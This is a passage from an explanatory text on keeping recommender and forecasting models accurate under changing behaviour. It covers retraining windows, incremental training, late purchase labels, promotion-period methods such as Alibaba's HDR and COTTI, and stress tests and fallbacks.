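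Meanwhile the true rate drifts in one direction by d points a day. The records are between 1 and n days older than tomorrow, or (n + 1)/2 days on average, so the forecast lags behind by d × (n + 1)/2. The expected squared error in forecasting the true rate is the variance plus the square of this lag:

error = 4/n + (d × (n + 1)/2)²

| Days averaged | Squared error, drift of 0.1 points a day | Squared error, drift of 1 point a day |
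|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 25.4 |
| 28 | 2.25 | 210 |

The best window is nine days with the slow drift and two days with the fast one. If the drift changed from slow to fast, a shop using a nine-day window would have a squared error 37 times larger, and switching to two days would remove most of the increase.

The best window depends on noise as much as on drift. If the daily rate varied by 10 points instead of 2, as it might for a product with few visitors, the best window under slow drift would be 27 days. *How Instacart Modernized the Prediction of Real Time Availability* describes a later redesign of Instacart's model that takes this into account. To estimate how often pickers normally find an item, the software uses the most local and recent sample that is large enough. That may be seven days of records from one store for organic bananas, or 180 days from stores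 nationwide for a rarely bought product.

The food delivery company DoorDash, by contrast, benefited from a longer training window. Its model predicts orders for each region and half-hour so that the company can plan how many drivers it needs, and in spring 2020 the predictions were far too low. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) reports that extending the training data from eight weeks to a full year improved the new model significantly, while using fewer records from before the pandemic made no difference or made the model worse.

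The two models probably use their history differently. DoorDash's model takes recent demand as an input, such as the number of orders 14 days earlier, so it starts from a current figure even if most of its training data are old. It uses the longer history to learn how demand depends on that figure, the weekday and holidays. The average in the made-up example has no such input, so old records pull it directly towards an outdated rate.

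DoorDash's improved model stayed within the company's target range 95% of the time in a three-week test, compared with 67% for the old model. The improved model also included other changes, such as replacing the date with the day of the week, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the longer window.

### Incremental training

A company that retrains every day on the last 30 days of data processes each day's records 30 times. Incremental training avoids this by starting each session from the model parameters saved after the previous one and training only on the new records.

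*Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (Egg, 2021) describes how the US food delivery company switched its restaurant recommender to incremental training. In a test with 80 days of data, the incremental model did at least as well as one trained from scratch each day. Egg reports that the switch cut computing costs by a factor of 45.

The model keeps its embeddings in a table with a fixed number of rows, which made it hard to add new restaurants. Grubhub solved this with a hash function, a formula that assigns a row to any restaurant, including restaurants that didn't exist when training began. Sometimes two restaurants share a row, and the model can't fully distinguish them. With 3 million rows, this happened to about 7% of restaurants.

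Retraining follows a schedule. *Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Paradigm for Pruning Online Recommendation System with Non-Stationary Data* (2020) describes the general procedure, in which the system collects records for a fixed interval, updates the model's parameters and deploys the result before the next interval ends. Training should go through the new records only a few times, because with too many passes the model overfits the latest batch and gets worse on all other data.

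### Passing patterns and forgotten habits

Updating a model on recent data doesn't distinguish lasting changes in behaviour from temporary ones. Suppose a shop estimates what share of visitors who see a fan will buy it, and each day moves that estimate 30% of the way towards the day's figure. The share is normally 2%, but it rises to 6% during a three-day heatwave. By the end of the heatwave, the estimate has risen from 2% to about 4.6%.

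The estimate rises to 3.2%, 4.0% and then 4.6%. It is highest on the first cool day, when the true rate is back at 2%, and takes ten cool days to come within 0.1 percentage points of that rate. A slower update would have overreacted less, but it would also have adapted more slowly to a permanent change.

In *How we knew COVID was over*, Katz describes a retraining mistake at Airbnb, where he leads a forecasting group. A large event brought one market a wave of early bookings, and the team updated its forecasting model ahead of schedule. The updated model treated the unusual quarter as normal, and its next two forecasts were too high. If the team had waited for the scheduled update, the model would have been trained on both the spike and the quieter period after it.

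The opposite risk is forgetting. With the 30% rule, days more than 30 days old together determine only about 0.002% of the estimate, so almost nothing remains of the previous December. A neural network forgets less evenly. If nobody sees a Christmas decoration between January and November, its embedding may hardly change, but the parameters shared across products keep changing, and the old embedding may no longer fit them.

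Combining several time spans reduces both risks. Instacart's redesigned model starts from an item's usual availability over 7 to 180 days, adjusts it using data from the last half-day to 30 days, and for frequently bought items also uses the latest report from a picker. A single report of an empty shelf can then change today's prediction, but the prediction still reflects the item's usual availability.

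### Purchases that arrive late

Frequent updates also cause a model to count people who haven't bought yet as people who decided not to buy. Suppose 10% of clicks on a product eventually lead to a purchase, but only 60% of those purchases happen on the same day. Out of 1,000 clicks, 60 lead to a purchase by midnight and 40 lead to one later. A model trained that night treats those 40 as refusals and learns a purchase rate of 6% instead of 10%.

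The shop could wait until nearly all purchases have arrived, but then it would lose the fresh data that it wanted. One correction lets it train at once:

1. Record every click immediately as a refusal.
2. When a purchase happens, add a second row with the same features as the original click, labelled as a purchase.
3. Convert the share of purchases that the model learns, b, into a purchase rate: b ÷ (1 − b).

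An ordinary day's data contains 1,000 refusals and 100 purchases, 60 from that day's clicks and 40 from earlier ones. The model learns b = 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9.1%. The formula converts this to 0.091 ÷ 0.909, which is the correct 10%.

The correction works when business is steady, because late purchases from earlier clicks make up for the purchases that today's clicks have yet to produce. After a sudden change, the two amounts no longer match. The table shows the first day of two such changes, assuming the timing of purchases stays the same.

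| | Clicks | Purchases recorded | Corrected rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000 | 60 + 40 = 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Purchase rate doubles | 1,000 | 120 + 40 = 160 | 16% | 20% |
| Number of visitors doubles | 2,000 | 120 + 40 = 160 | 8% | 10% |

In the last row, the corrected rate falls even though visitors are as willing to buy as before. A shop with many new customers in March 2020 could have wrongly concluded that these customers were less interested in its products. The error shrinks as the late purchases come in, so a company can recheck the figures a few days later before acting on them.

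### How often to retrain

Grubhub compared retraining schedules on its own customers. Weekly retraining raised the purchase rate by 2.5% and daily retraining by 20.3%, relative to a recommender that was never retrained. Egg concludes that Grubhub needs to update its recommender at least daily. The jump between weekly and daily is surprisingly large, and the table of results omits the margin of error and the length of the experiments, so the figures aren't a reliable guide to what other companies would gain.

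*X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a production model that predicts clicks on adverts and handles roughly 100,000 requests a second. Without updates, its advantage over the company's previous model shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, so the team trains it further each day on the last three days of data.

That decline is gentle, perhaps partly because the model combines a stored summary of a person's older behaviour with their most recent actions, which it reads when the request arrives. Someone who starts looking at tents this morning can get different adverts this afternoon, even though the model's parameters are from yesterday. Retraining is needed only when such actions come to imply something different.

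Whether to retrain on a schedule or only after an alarm depends on cost and delay. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compares policies on 13 data streams. When retraining cost little, either constant retraining or a simple two-response rule had the highest average score on every stream. When retraining cost much more, a policy that could also alert an engineer or return to an earlier model beat constant retraining on six of the 13 streams.

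*When to Retrain* (2026) finds a fixed schedule more robust than drift alarms when a new model takes a long time to deploy. The change that set off the alarm may be over before the new model is in use. But *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a cautious policy of updating only when it seemed worthwhile did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. Its tests included delayed labels. All three studies are comparisons on test data, so they are weaker evidence about a busy shop than an experiment on its customers would be.

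### Overrides and simpler rules

When a model adapts too slowly, its operators can change how the system uses its predictions. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* reports that Instacart's models needed many observations before they adapted, so the company adjusted the thresholds that determine which items customers can order. It could set these thresholds separately for each retailer, location and product category without retraining the models.

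Suppose the model gives toilet paper an 80% chance of being in stock when the real chance is 50%, and the app offers everything above 70%. Raising the threshold to 90% for toilet paper alone prevents most orders for rolls that are out of stock, without affecting other products. But customers then can't order the rolls that are in stock. Pickers also report less often on hidden items, which may slow the model's recovery.

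Someone has to remove such an override later, because once shelves are full again and the model correctly predicts an 80% chance that pickers will find toilet paper, a 90% threshold would still hide it. Instacart also used a milder measure, marking items as low in stock but letting customers request them anyway. It reports more orders and fewer baskets with hard-to-find items as a result, but gives no figures.

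Amazon seems to have made a different kind of override. Nozzle's chief executive told Heaven that Amazon normally favours sellers who use its warehouses, but that in spring 2020 its ranking appeared to favour sellers who delivered orders themselves. He inferred this from outside the company. If he was right, the change relieved overloaded warehouses but would not have corrected any error about what customers wanted.

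A shop can also replace the model with a simple rule, such as showing yesterday's bestsellers in the customer's region. The list needs no training and adapts overnight. It should work best when many people want the same things, as the readers of Der Standard did in March 2020. It also needs a stock check, because it would have put toilet paper at the top of every page just as shops were running out. Going back to an earlier version of the model is useful after a faulty update, but in March 2020 the earlier versions had been trained on even older data.

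### When behaviour partly returned to normal

Companies that had adapted to the pandemic then had to decide which pandemic habits would last. At Der Standard, nearly all clicks in the March 2020 week were on articles related to the virus, and almost half were a year later. Kolb and colleagues also measured how much the keywords of recommended articles overlapped. The overlap rose to 14 times its pre-pandemic level in the first wave, then fell to 2.4 times that level by the third.

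In *What COVID did to our forecasting models*, Katz writes that Airbnb's total bookings had largely recovered by late 2021, but guests still booked closer to their trips than before the pandemic. He cites a 2025 journal article he co-authored, which found this in four large US cities. The share of stays lasting at least 28 nights had nearly doubled during the pandemic and also remained well above its 2019 level.

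Total bookings can therefore recover even if their timing has changed for good. Suppose Airbnb had 10,000 bookings a day before and after the pandemic, but the share for trips starting within a month rose from 40% to 55%. A forecast with the right total and the old share would predict 4,000 of these bookings instead of 5,500. Airbnb now forecasts the number of bookings and their timing separately and multiplies the two, so its analysts can see which forecast is wrong.

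Retraining did not always remove pandemic-era assumptions from a model. Airbnb's team had built an assumption into its model about the unusual pattern of cancellations during the worst of the pandemic, and it stayed there after behaviour returned to normal. Each routine update refitted the model with the assumption still in place and seemed to work, but the forecasts kept missing in the same direction until someone investigated and changed the model's structure.

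Katz concludes from this that if a miss is within the model's normal range of error, the team should leave the model alone until the next scheduled update. If the model's assumptions still hold but its numbers are out of date, newer data will help. If the model keeps missing in the same direction after several updates, its structure is probably wrong.

Airbnb also improved its demand forecasts by changing the model's structure. The old model grouped destinations by how similar they had been before 2020. Some of those destinations recovered quickly and others stayed flat for months, so updating the old model made its estimates swing from quarter to quarter. Airbnb reports that grouping destinations by location and by how they were recovering cut the error by slightly more than half compared with updating alone. A recommender could have a similar problem if it groups customers by what they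 had in common before the pandemic, since two people who both bought office clothes in 2019 may have had little in common by 2021.

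## Preparing for changes that can be foreseen

A shop knows the date of its next sale months ahead, so it can prepare its models in advance, as nobody could for the pandemic in March 2020. But it doesn't know how strongly shoppers will respond, or to which offers. The sale causes promotional drift, a combination of several kinds of change in the data, most of which reverse within days.

### What a promotion changes

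Sales events are common. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, counts 33 promotions on its marketplace Taobao in 2022, which together took up about half the year.

Promotions change what people buy. During the American sales around Thanksgiving in 2026, purchases of basic clothing were 301% above the October average and purchases of personal care products were 320% above it, according to Adobe figures in etailment's *US-Cyber-Week* (2026).

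A sale also changes how often a click becomes a purchase. On Taobao, the conversion rate falls before a sale, surges during it and then recovers, presumably because shoppers put off buying until prices drop. A model trained on the latest data can therefore be less accurate than one trained on older data. Suppose 4% of clicks normally lead to a purchase, 2% do in the days before a sale, and 8% do once it starts. When the sale starts, a model fitted to the days just before it predicts a quarter of the true rate, while one still using last month's figure predicts half.

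The mix of visitors and products shifts too. Chan and colleagues measured the share of all clicks that came from one group of users looking at one product category, separately for clicks that did and didn't lead to a purchase.

| Share of clicks from one user group on one category | Ordinary day | Sale, September 2022 | Sale, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among clicks without a purchase | 0.024% | 1.101% | 1.152% |
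| Among clicks with a purchase | 0.094% | 0.360% | 0.357% |

On the ordinary day, this combination of group and category was four times as common among purchases as among other clicks, so a click of this kind was more likely than average to end in a purchase. During both sales, it was less likely than average. A model that had learned the ordinary pattern would misjudge the overall purchase rate and also rank some products in the wrong order. The paper doesn't identify the group or the category, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

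Both errors appeared in Alibaba's live system. During the 6.18 sale in June, the model predicted only a third of the actual purchases. Its AUC, which measures how often it ranked a purchase above a non-purchase, fell by as much as 10%.

The meaning of a label, such as a click, can also change during a promotion. *Expanding Click and Buy rates* (2019) describes a jewellery website where customers clicked on the same discounted product several times on promotional days. Clicks on recommendations reached about 20%, but only half of them were on different products. A model that learned from every click would have overestimated interest in the recommendations.

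### Reusing data from earlier promotions

Alibaba's model counts a purchase if it happens within three days of the click, so labels from the first day of a sale are incomplete at first. This limits the obvious remedy of training on the newest data as quickly as possible. Corrections for late purchases assume that people take about as long to buy as before, but a sale also changes that timing.

Earlier promotions have complete labels and, judging by the table above, they seem to resemble one another. Chan and colleagues' method, Historical Data Reuse (HDR), uses data from these promotions in three steps.

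1. It describes each day by a list of numbers, including the conversion rates of the three previous days and the share of adverts shown for categories such as cosmetics and personal care. It then finds the two past days whose lists are most similar to today's.
2. It gives the old purchases more or less weight, depending on how common purchases seem to be today.
3. It trains a small added network, TransBlock, on the reweighted data. TransBlock converts the main model's ordinary purchase probability into one for the sale.

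The second step has to estimate today's purchase rate before the purchases are known. It does so from the model's own scores, assuming that buyers and non-buyers each receive the same range of scores as in the earlier sale. Suppose the model gave a high score to 60% of the clicks that led to a purchase in the old sale and to 10% of the others. This morning, 14% of clicks have a high score. If b is today's purchase rate, then

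60% × b + 10% × (1 − b) = 14%

so b is 8%. If the rate in the old sale was 5%, each old purchase gets a weight of 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, and each click without a purchase gets 92 ÷ 95 = 0.97. HDR also pulls its estimate towards the old rate, to stop the weights from becoming extreme.

Alibaba bases this estimate on the first ten hours of the day, so the adapted model isn't ready until about 11 in the morning. The researchers consider the delay acceptable because most purchases happen later in the day. A shop whose sale items sell out at midnight would lose most of the benefit.

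For the third step, let p be the main model's probability of a purchase. TransBlock estimates v, the chance that someone who wouldn't normally buy does so in the sale, and u, the chance that a normal buyer does not:

sale probability = p + v × (1 − p) − u × p

With p = 4%, v = 5% and u = 10%, the result is 4% + 4.8% − 0.4% = 8.4%. TransBlock learns quickly from the old data while the main model hardly changes. This matters because Alibaba's model overfits when it trains on the same records twice.

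The researchers tested the method on a September 2022 sale, using earlier records for training. A ratio of 1 in the last column means the model predicted the right number of purchases.

| Model | AUC | Predicted ÷ actual purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Daily updates only | 0.793 | 0.47 |
| With a field that marks promotions | 0.801 | 0.48 |
| Retrained directly on old promotions | 0.779 | 0.72 |
| HDR without reweighting | 0.874 | 0.80 |
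| HDR without TransBlock | 0.771 | 0.86 |
| HDR | 0.875 | 0.99 |

Reweighting corrected the number of purchases but had almost no effect on the order, which only TransBlock improved. The promotion field had surprisingly little effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model lost what it had learned about the field during weeks of updates on ordinary days. If so, recording the right variable isn't enough for a model that keeps training on new data.

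In an A/B test during the Double 11 sale of 2022, HDR raised the conversion rate by 16% and revenue per thousand adverts shown by 9%. Some error remained. On 31 October, HDR's predicted conversion rate for sports shoes was 74% of the actual rate, compared with 5% for the old model.

### When the next promotion is different

HDR depends on the next sale resembling an earlier one. Taobao used to offer vouchers such as 50 yuan off a basket of 300, and some customers bought extra products to reach the minimum and returned them later. Inside Retail's *Taobao’s Double 11 reset* reports that the company has since replaced these vouchers with a discount on each item. A model trained on the old sales could keep recommending cheap products that fill up a basket, although customers no longer need them to get a discount.

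Shoppers are also reaching products in new ways, through chatbots and other AI tools. In October 2026, about 5% of purchases on the Chinese video platform Douyin came through chatbot links, according to a research firm's estimate in The Straits Times' *China’s Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*. In the United States, traffic from AI tools to shopping sites on Cyber Monday was 91% higher than a year earlier, according to Adobe data in CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time*.

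These visitors' behaviour also changed. They were 17% more likely to buy than other visitors on Cyber Monday 2025 and 72% more likely a year later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). A model that had learned the 2025 figure would have underestimated how likely they were to buy in 2026. Adobe doesn't give their share of all visits, so the overall damage might be small.

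Chan and colleagues acknowledge that old data can become obsolete, particularly because each promotion brings new advertising campaigns, but they saw no harm from this in practice. They say this is because TransBlock has few parameters and learns broad differences, such as those between categories, rather than details of individual campaigns. That might protect it against new adverts, but a new discount rule could change the broad pattern too.

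A recommendation system can also take the discount as an input. *Cheaper is Better* (2026) describes a network that estimates how strongly each user responds to discounts, then adjusts the estimate for the promotion period. It learns the response from past purchases, which are rarer than clicks but are better evidence of what discount persuades someone. Taobao's new discounts suit this approach better than its old vouchers did, because the amount a voucher took off one product depended on what else was in the basket.

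An adaptation for sales also has to end when the sale does. *Reacting to Variations in Product Demand* (2018) tested conversion models built for steep changes in demand, including during a Black Friday week. These models helped most when demand was extreme, but sometimes did worse than the ordinary model when demand was moderate. The losses were smaller than the gains, but a shop has many more moderate days than extreme ones.

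### COTTI's three parts

*COTTI* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel booking service. Two of its three parts affect training, and the third changes the scores during a sale.

The first part aligns each user's ordinary and promotional histories, on the assumption that a person's tastes persist during a sale. A network turns each history into an embedding and is trained to make a user's two embeddings more similar to each other than to those of other users. The alignment is weaker for users whose two histories are very different.

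The second part reweights the training examples from promotions. The further an item is from the user's ordinary interests, the less the example counts, because many clicks in a sale are idle browsing. With the paper's setting, if one example is two units of standardised distance closer to the user's history than another, it gets about 20 times the weight. The rule ignores whether the user paid, so it also reduces the influence of out-of-character purchases. For example, if a customer who always books economy flights bought a luxury hotel package because it was half price, the model would learn little from the purchase.

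### Raising scores near the peak

The third part leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its output. The model first produces a logit, h, which can be any number. The function σ(h) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ʰ) turns it into a probability. COTTI adds a correction before this conversion:

adjusted probability = σ(h + α(t) × tanh(β × U))

α(t) = κ × exp(−(t − t_peak)² ÷ (2s²))

α(t) is a bell curve over time. It reaches its maximum, κ, at the peak of the sale, which the company takes from its campaign schedule, and s sets its width according to the busiest hours of earlier sales. U measures how uncertain the model is. To calculate it, the system repeats the last stage of the prediction ten times with random parts of the network switched off and takes the variance of the ten logits. The function tanh turns this into a number between 0 and 1, with β determining how fast it rises.

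Huang and colleagues don't disclose κ, so the following correction of 0.4 is hypothetical. In this example, an item has a logit of −3 and constant uncertainty.

| Time | Correction | Logit | Purchase probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long before the sale | 0 | −3.00 | 4.7% |
| Two widths (2s) from the peak | 0.05 | −2.95 | 5.0% |
| One width from the peak | 0.24 | −2.76 | 6.0% |
| At the peak | 0.40 | −2.60 | 6.9% |

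The correction can also change the ranking, because uncertain items get a bigger increase. A second item with a logit of −2.8 and a correction of only 0.1 starts ahead of the first but falls behind it at the peak, at −2.7 against −2.6. Two items can swap places only if their logits differ by less than α(t), so the adjustment can't move a very unlikely purchase to the top.

The correction's weakness is that it bases the size of the increase on the model's uncertainty. A model that is unsure about an item could be predicting too high as easily as too low, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty doesn't justify raising the score. Because the correction can't lower scores, it makes the predictions worse if a sale flops.

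A single peak may not fit today's sales well either. Singles' Day, another name for Double 11, once lasted one day, but the 2026 event ran from 7 October to 11 November, according to The Standard's *China's Singles Day sales rise 4.8pc to 1.78 trillion yuan*. An analyst quoted there says shoppers no longer feel they have to buy on one particular night. A curve narrow enough for one evening would miss most of such a season, while one wide enough to cover the season would barely distinguish its busiest day.

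### How well COTTI works

The offline test used more than 100 million records from 11 November 2025. TEN is a competing method that also transfers knowledge between ordinary and promotional periods.

| System | AUC | Predicted ÷ actual purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Daily updates only | 0.7902 | 0.93 |
| With promotion features | 0.7981 | 1.05 |
| HDR | 0.8001 | 0.93 |
| TEN | 0.8101 | 0.93 |
| TEN with COTTI's score adjustment | 0.8123 | not reported |
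| COTTI without score adjustment | 0.8102 | 0.94 |
| COTTI | 0.8127 | 0.94 |

COTTI leads TEN by 0.0026, but only by 0.0004 when TEN uses the same score adjustment. The two training steps therefore add very little that TEN doesn't already have, and a company with a good promotion model could adopt only the adjustment. This would slow the system modestly, reducing the requests it handles per second by 4.5%.

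HDR raised AUC by only 0.010 here, compared with 0.082 in Alibaba's earlier test. One likely reason is that the ordinary Fliggy model already predicted 93% of purchases during the sale, whereas the Taobao model predicted 47%, leaving less error to correct. Huang and colleagues don't fully describe how they adapted the competing systems, so they may have tuned those systems less carefully. A shop should measure how well its existing model predicts purchases during a sale before it builds either system.

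From 1 to 10 December 2025, an online test on a quarter of Fliggy's traffic compared COTTI with HDR, which the site was using at the time. COTTI's conversion rate was 3.14% higher and its revenue per thousand recommendations was 2.68% higher. However, Huang and colleagues don't report how many users were in each group, how they assigned them, or whether anything else changed during the test. They also give no margin of error and don't explain how they treated refunds, which matter when people book trips on impulse.

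Another limitation is that the test ended two days before the Double 12 sale on 12 December, so it may have measured the run-up rather than the peak that the score adjustment is for. Fliggy then switched all its traffic to COTTI for the sale, so there was no comparison group for that period.

Users who tried something new got slightly worse recommendations in one respect. In categories absent from a user's history, the reweighting step raised AUC by 0.0028 but reduced the share of purchased items among the top recommendations by 0.08 percentage points. In a separate comparison, aligning the histories reduced that share by 0.04 points. In familiar categories, reweighting increased it by 0.34 points. The losses are tiny, and without the number of purchases nobody can tell whether they are real. However, a rule that gives less weight to unusual purchases would be expected to cause such losses,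 and shops most want customers to try something new during a sale.

### ELBO_TDS and artificial drift

HDR and COTTI both require advance notice of a sale. The Shopee method ELBO_TDS is instead designed to make a model less sensitive to any short-term change, scheduled or not.

Zhu and colleagues first measured how the features in Shopee's data drift. For statistics such as an item's click rate over three days, they calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which stayed below 4 for most items. They also compared the distribution of features on different days and found that the differences grew little as the gap between the days increased. They concluded that behaviour fluctuates around a stable core within "a manageable time window".

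Counting an item as stable when its coefficient is just below 4 is a loose standard, because an item with an average click rate of 2% could have a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points and still qualify. The second finding is better evidence for a stable core, because a steady trend would have made distant days less alike.

The researchers then imitated the drift by making altered copies of each training record:

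- They divide each statistic into ranges and move it up or down by a few ranges at random. With a limit of 3, a click rate in range 12 can end up anywhere from range 9 to range 15.
- They hide random actions in the user's history.
- They switch off the embeddings of some categories at random.

Each copy changes only some of the features, so that it still looks like a record that could occur.

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

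loss = prediction loss + α × (reconstruction loss + agreement loss)

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for wrong predictions of clicks and purchases, computed only on the real records. The agreement loss is the average squared distance between the embeddings of the altered copies and their mean, so minimizing it pushes the model to give all versions of a record similar embeddings. The fixed weight α balances the losses and is unrelated to COTTI's α(t).

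The agreement loss alone has a useless solution, in which every user gets the same embedding. The reconstruction loss prevents this by requiring a second network to recover the user's and the item's features from their embeddings. In the paper's example, many people like iPhones, but some of them want the newest model regardless of price. An embedding that recorded only the shared interest would lose that difference.

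### Results at Shopee

In an offline test on 13 days of Shopee data, with the last day kept for testing, the method raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.804 for clicks and from 0.892 to 0.893 for purchases. Training on altered records without the two extra losses made almost no difference. On the full dataset, with training continued daily, the method improved on ordinary incremental training by a daily average of 0.93% for clicks and 0.69% for purchases.

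Outsiders can check the method on a public dataset from a short-video app, but the models tested there could barely predict which video a particular user would like. AUC for predicting likes rose from 0.905 to 0.911 with the method. When items were compared only within each user's own list, AUC rose from 0.509 to 0.519, where guessing would give 0.5. The high overall AUC therefore came mostly from predicting which users and videos attract likes in general.

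The strongest evidence is a two-week online test in which the value of sales per user was 2.33% higher than with a system that used incremental training alone. A major promotion happened to begin during the test. The incremental system's AUC dropped sharply, while the new system's dropped less and recovered sooner. This was one event, but neither system was specially prepared for it, so it is a fair test of the claim that the method helps with sudden changes.

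### Why a pandemic would break the stable core

Shopee's full dataset covers 40 days, which is long enough to show that shoppers return to their habits after a sale but too short to include a change of season or a lasting change in how people live. Zhu and colleagues limit their claim to short periods, and the design of the method suggests what would happen over longer ones.

The altered copies stay close to values that have already occurred. If toilet paper moves from range 12 to range 40 in a week, as it might have in March 2020, copies altered by at most 3 ranges will not cover the jump. Raising the limit to 30 would cover it, but would also teach the model to treat a product hardly anyone buys much like a bestseller. In tests, altering the values too much made predictions worse, especially for rare outcomes such as purchases.

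The model has learned to ignore smaller changes, such as a move from range 12 to range 15, because they usually reverse. At the start of a pandemic, however, the same move is the first sign of a lasting change, so the model would react later than an ordinary one.

The copies also change the inputs without giving the model any new outcomes to learn from. They can prepare it for covariate shift, but not for a week when the same commuter, with the same history, stops buying train tickets and office shirts. After a promotion, the old relation between history and purchases mostly returns, so ignoring the disturbance is sensible. In 2020, much of that relation did not return for months. A company that uses such a method still needs incremental training on recent outcomes and an alarm for errors that persist after the model should have recovered.

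### Stress tests for changes without a date

Developers can test in advance how a system would respond to a pandemic or a new fashion in sunglasses, even though they can't predict when one will arrive. In a stress test, they feed the system inputs that are rare or absent today and record which step fails.

NIST's very large test of face recognition on masked faces needed only old photographs and software to draw the masks. A developer could have run a smaller version in 2019 and learned that some algorithms failed to detect a face behind a mask.

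Such tests should also combine conditions. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, sunglasses and blur together caused far more errors than the results for each alone suggested. Five conditions make only ten pairs, so testing every pair is practical.

Face recognition suits simulation because drawing a mask on a photo doesn't change who is in it. Developers of a recommender system can simulate a shopper whose basket suddenly triples in size, but not what that shopper will want next. They can therefore test for mechanical failures, such as recommending products that have sold out, but can't measure how good the recommendations are.

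Replaying a real disruption gets around this, because the outcomes are on record. The developer trains the model on data up to the day before the disruption and tests it on the days that followed. Chan and colleagues did this offline and found that the daily model would predict fewer than half of the purchases in a sale. A shop with records from spring 2020 could do the same with the first weeks of the pandemic. The next shock will affect different products, so the result is only a rough guide to how far performance might fall and how long recovery might take.

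### Thresholds chosen in advance

Once a stress test has shown that scores shift under a certain condition, the operator can calculate a threshold for that condition before it becomes common. Ozturk and colleagues, for example, set separate thresholds for beards. An airport could similarly use drawn masks to calculate a threshold for comparing two masked faces, and keep it ready.

Setting the threshold takes many comparisons. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a million pairs of strangers produce about 10 false matches, and chance alone could easily make it 7 or 13. Ten million pairs produce about 100, give or take 10, which is precise enough for most purposes. Masks drawn onto photos only approximate real ones, so the operator should also check the threshold against pictures of people wearing real masks as soon as some are available.

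A system that uses different thresholds for different conditions must recognise the condition correctly, because a face with the wrong label gets the wrong threshold. This is a reason to prepare thresholds for a few conditions that a detector can identify reliably, rather than for every hairstyle.

The closest example in online shopping is Instacart, which let customers order an item only if the probability that it was in stock met an adjustable threshold. However, the company changed this threshold when the pandemic was already under way. A shop could write the rule beforehand. For example, if pickers find less than 80% of the items in a category for three hours, the threshold rises from 70% to 90%. It returns to 70% after pickers have found more than 90% of the items for two days, so nobody has to remember to end the override.

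### Fallbacks and rehearsals

A fallback is what the system does when its model is no longer good enough. Face ID's fallback is the passcode, which owners already knew how to use when masks became common.

The fallback for a border gate is an officer, but there may be too few officers to handle a surge in rejections. In the earlier example of a day at the gates, false rejections rose from 30 to 500 when everyone wore a mask. If an officer needs three minutes for each, the work rises from an hour and a half a day to 25 hours. An airport staffed for an hour and a half of checks would have long queues, even though the fallback worked as intended. The airport could find this out with little disruption by closing some gates on a quiet morning and timing the queue.

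For a recommender, the fallback may be a list of recent bestsellers that are in stock. The shop can test this fallback by showing the list to a random 1% of visitors every week. This confirms that the list still loads and that the stock check works. It also measures how much more visitors buy when they see the model's recommendations instead, so the team can tell when the model no longer adds enough sales to justify keeping it.

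Methods for promotions also need to be reversible. HDR makes this fairly easy because the main model keeps updating separately each day, so the operator can return to it. In COTTI, setting κ to zero removes the score adjustment and restores the model's own probabilities, although the effects of the two training steps remain. The system Huang and colleagues tested had no automatic switch, so if a sale attracts fewer buyers than expected, somebody has to notice that the predictions are too high and turn the adjustment off.
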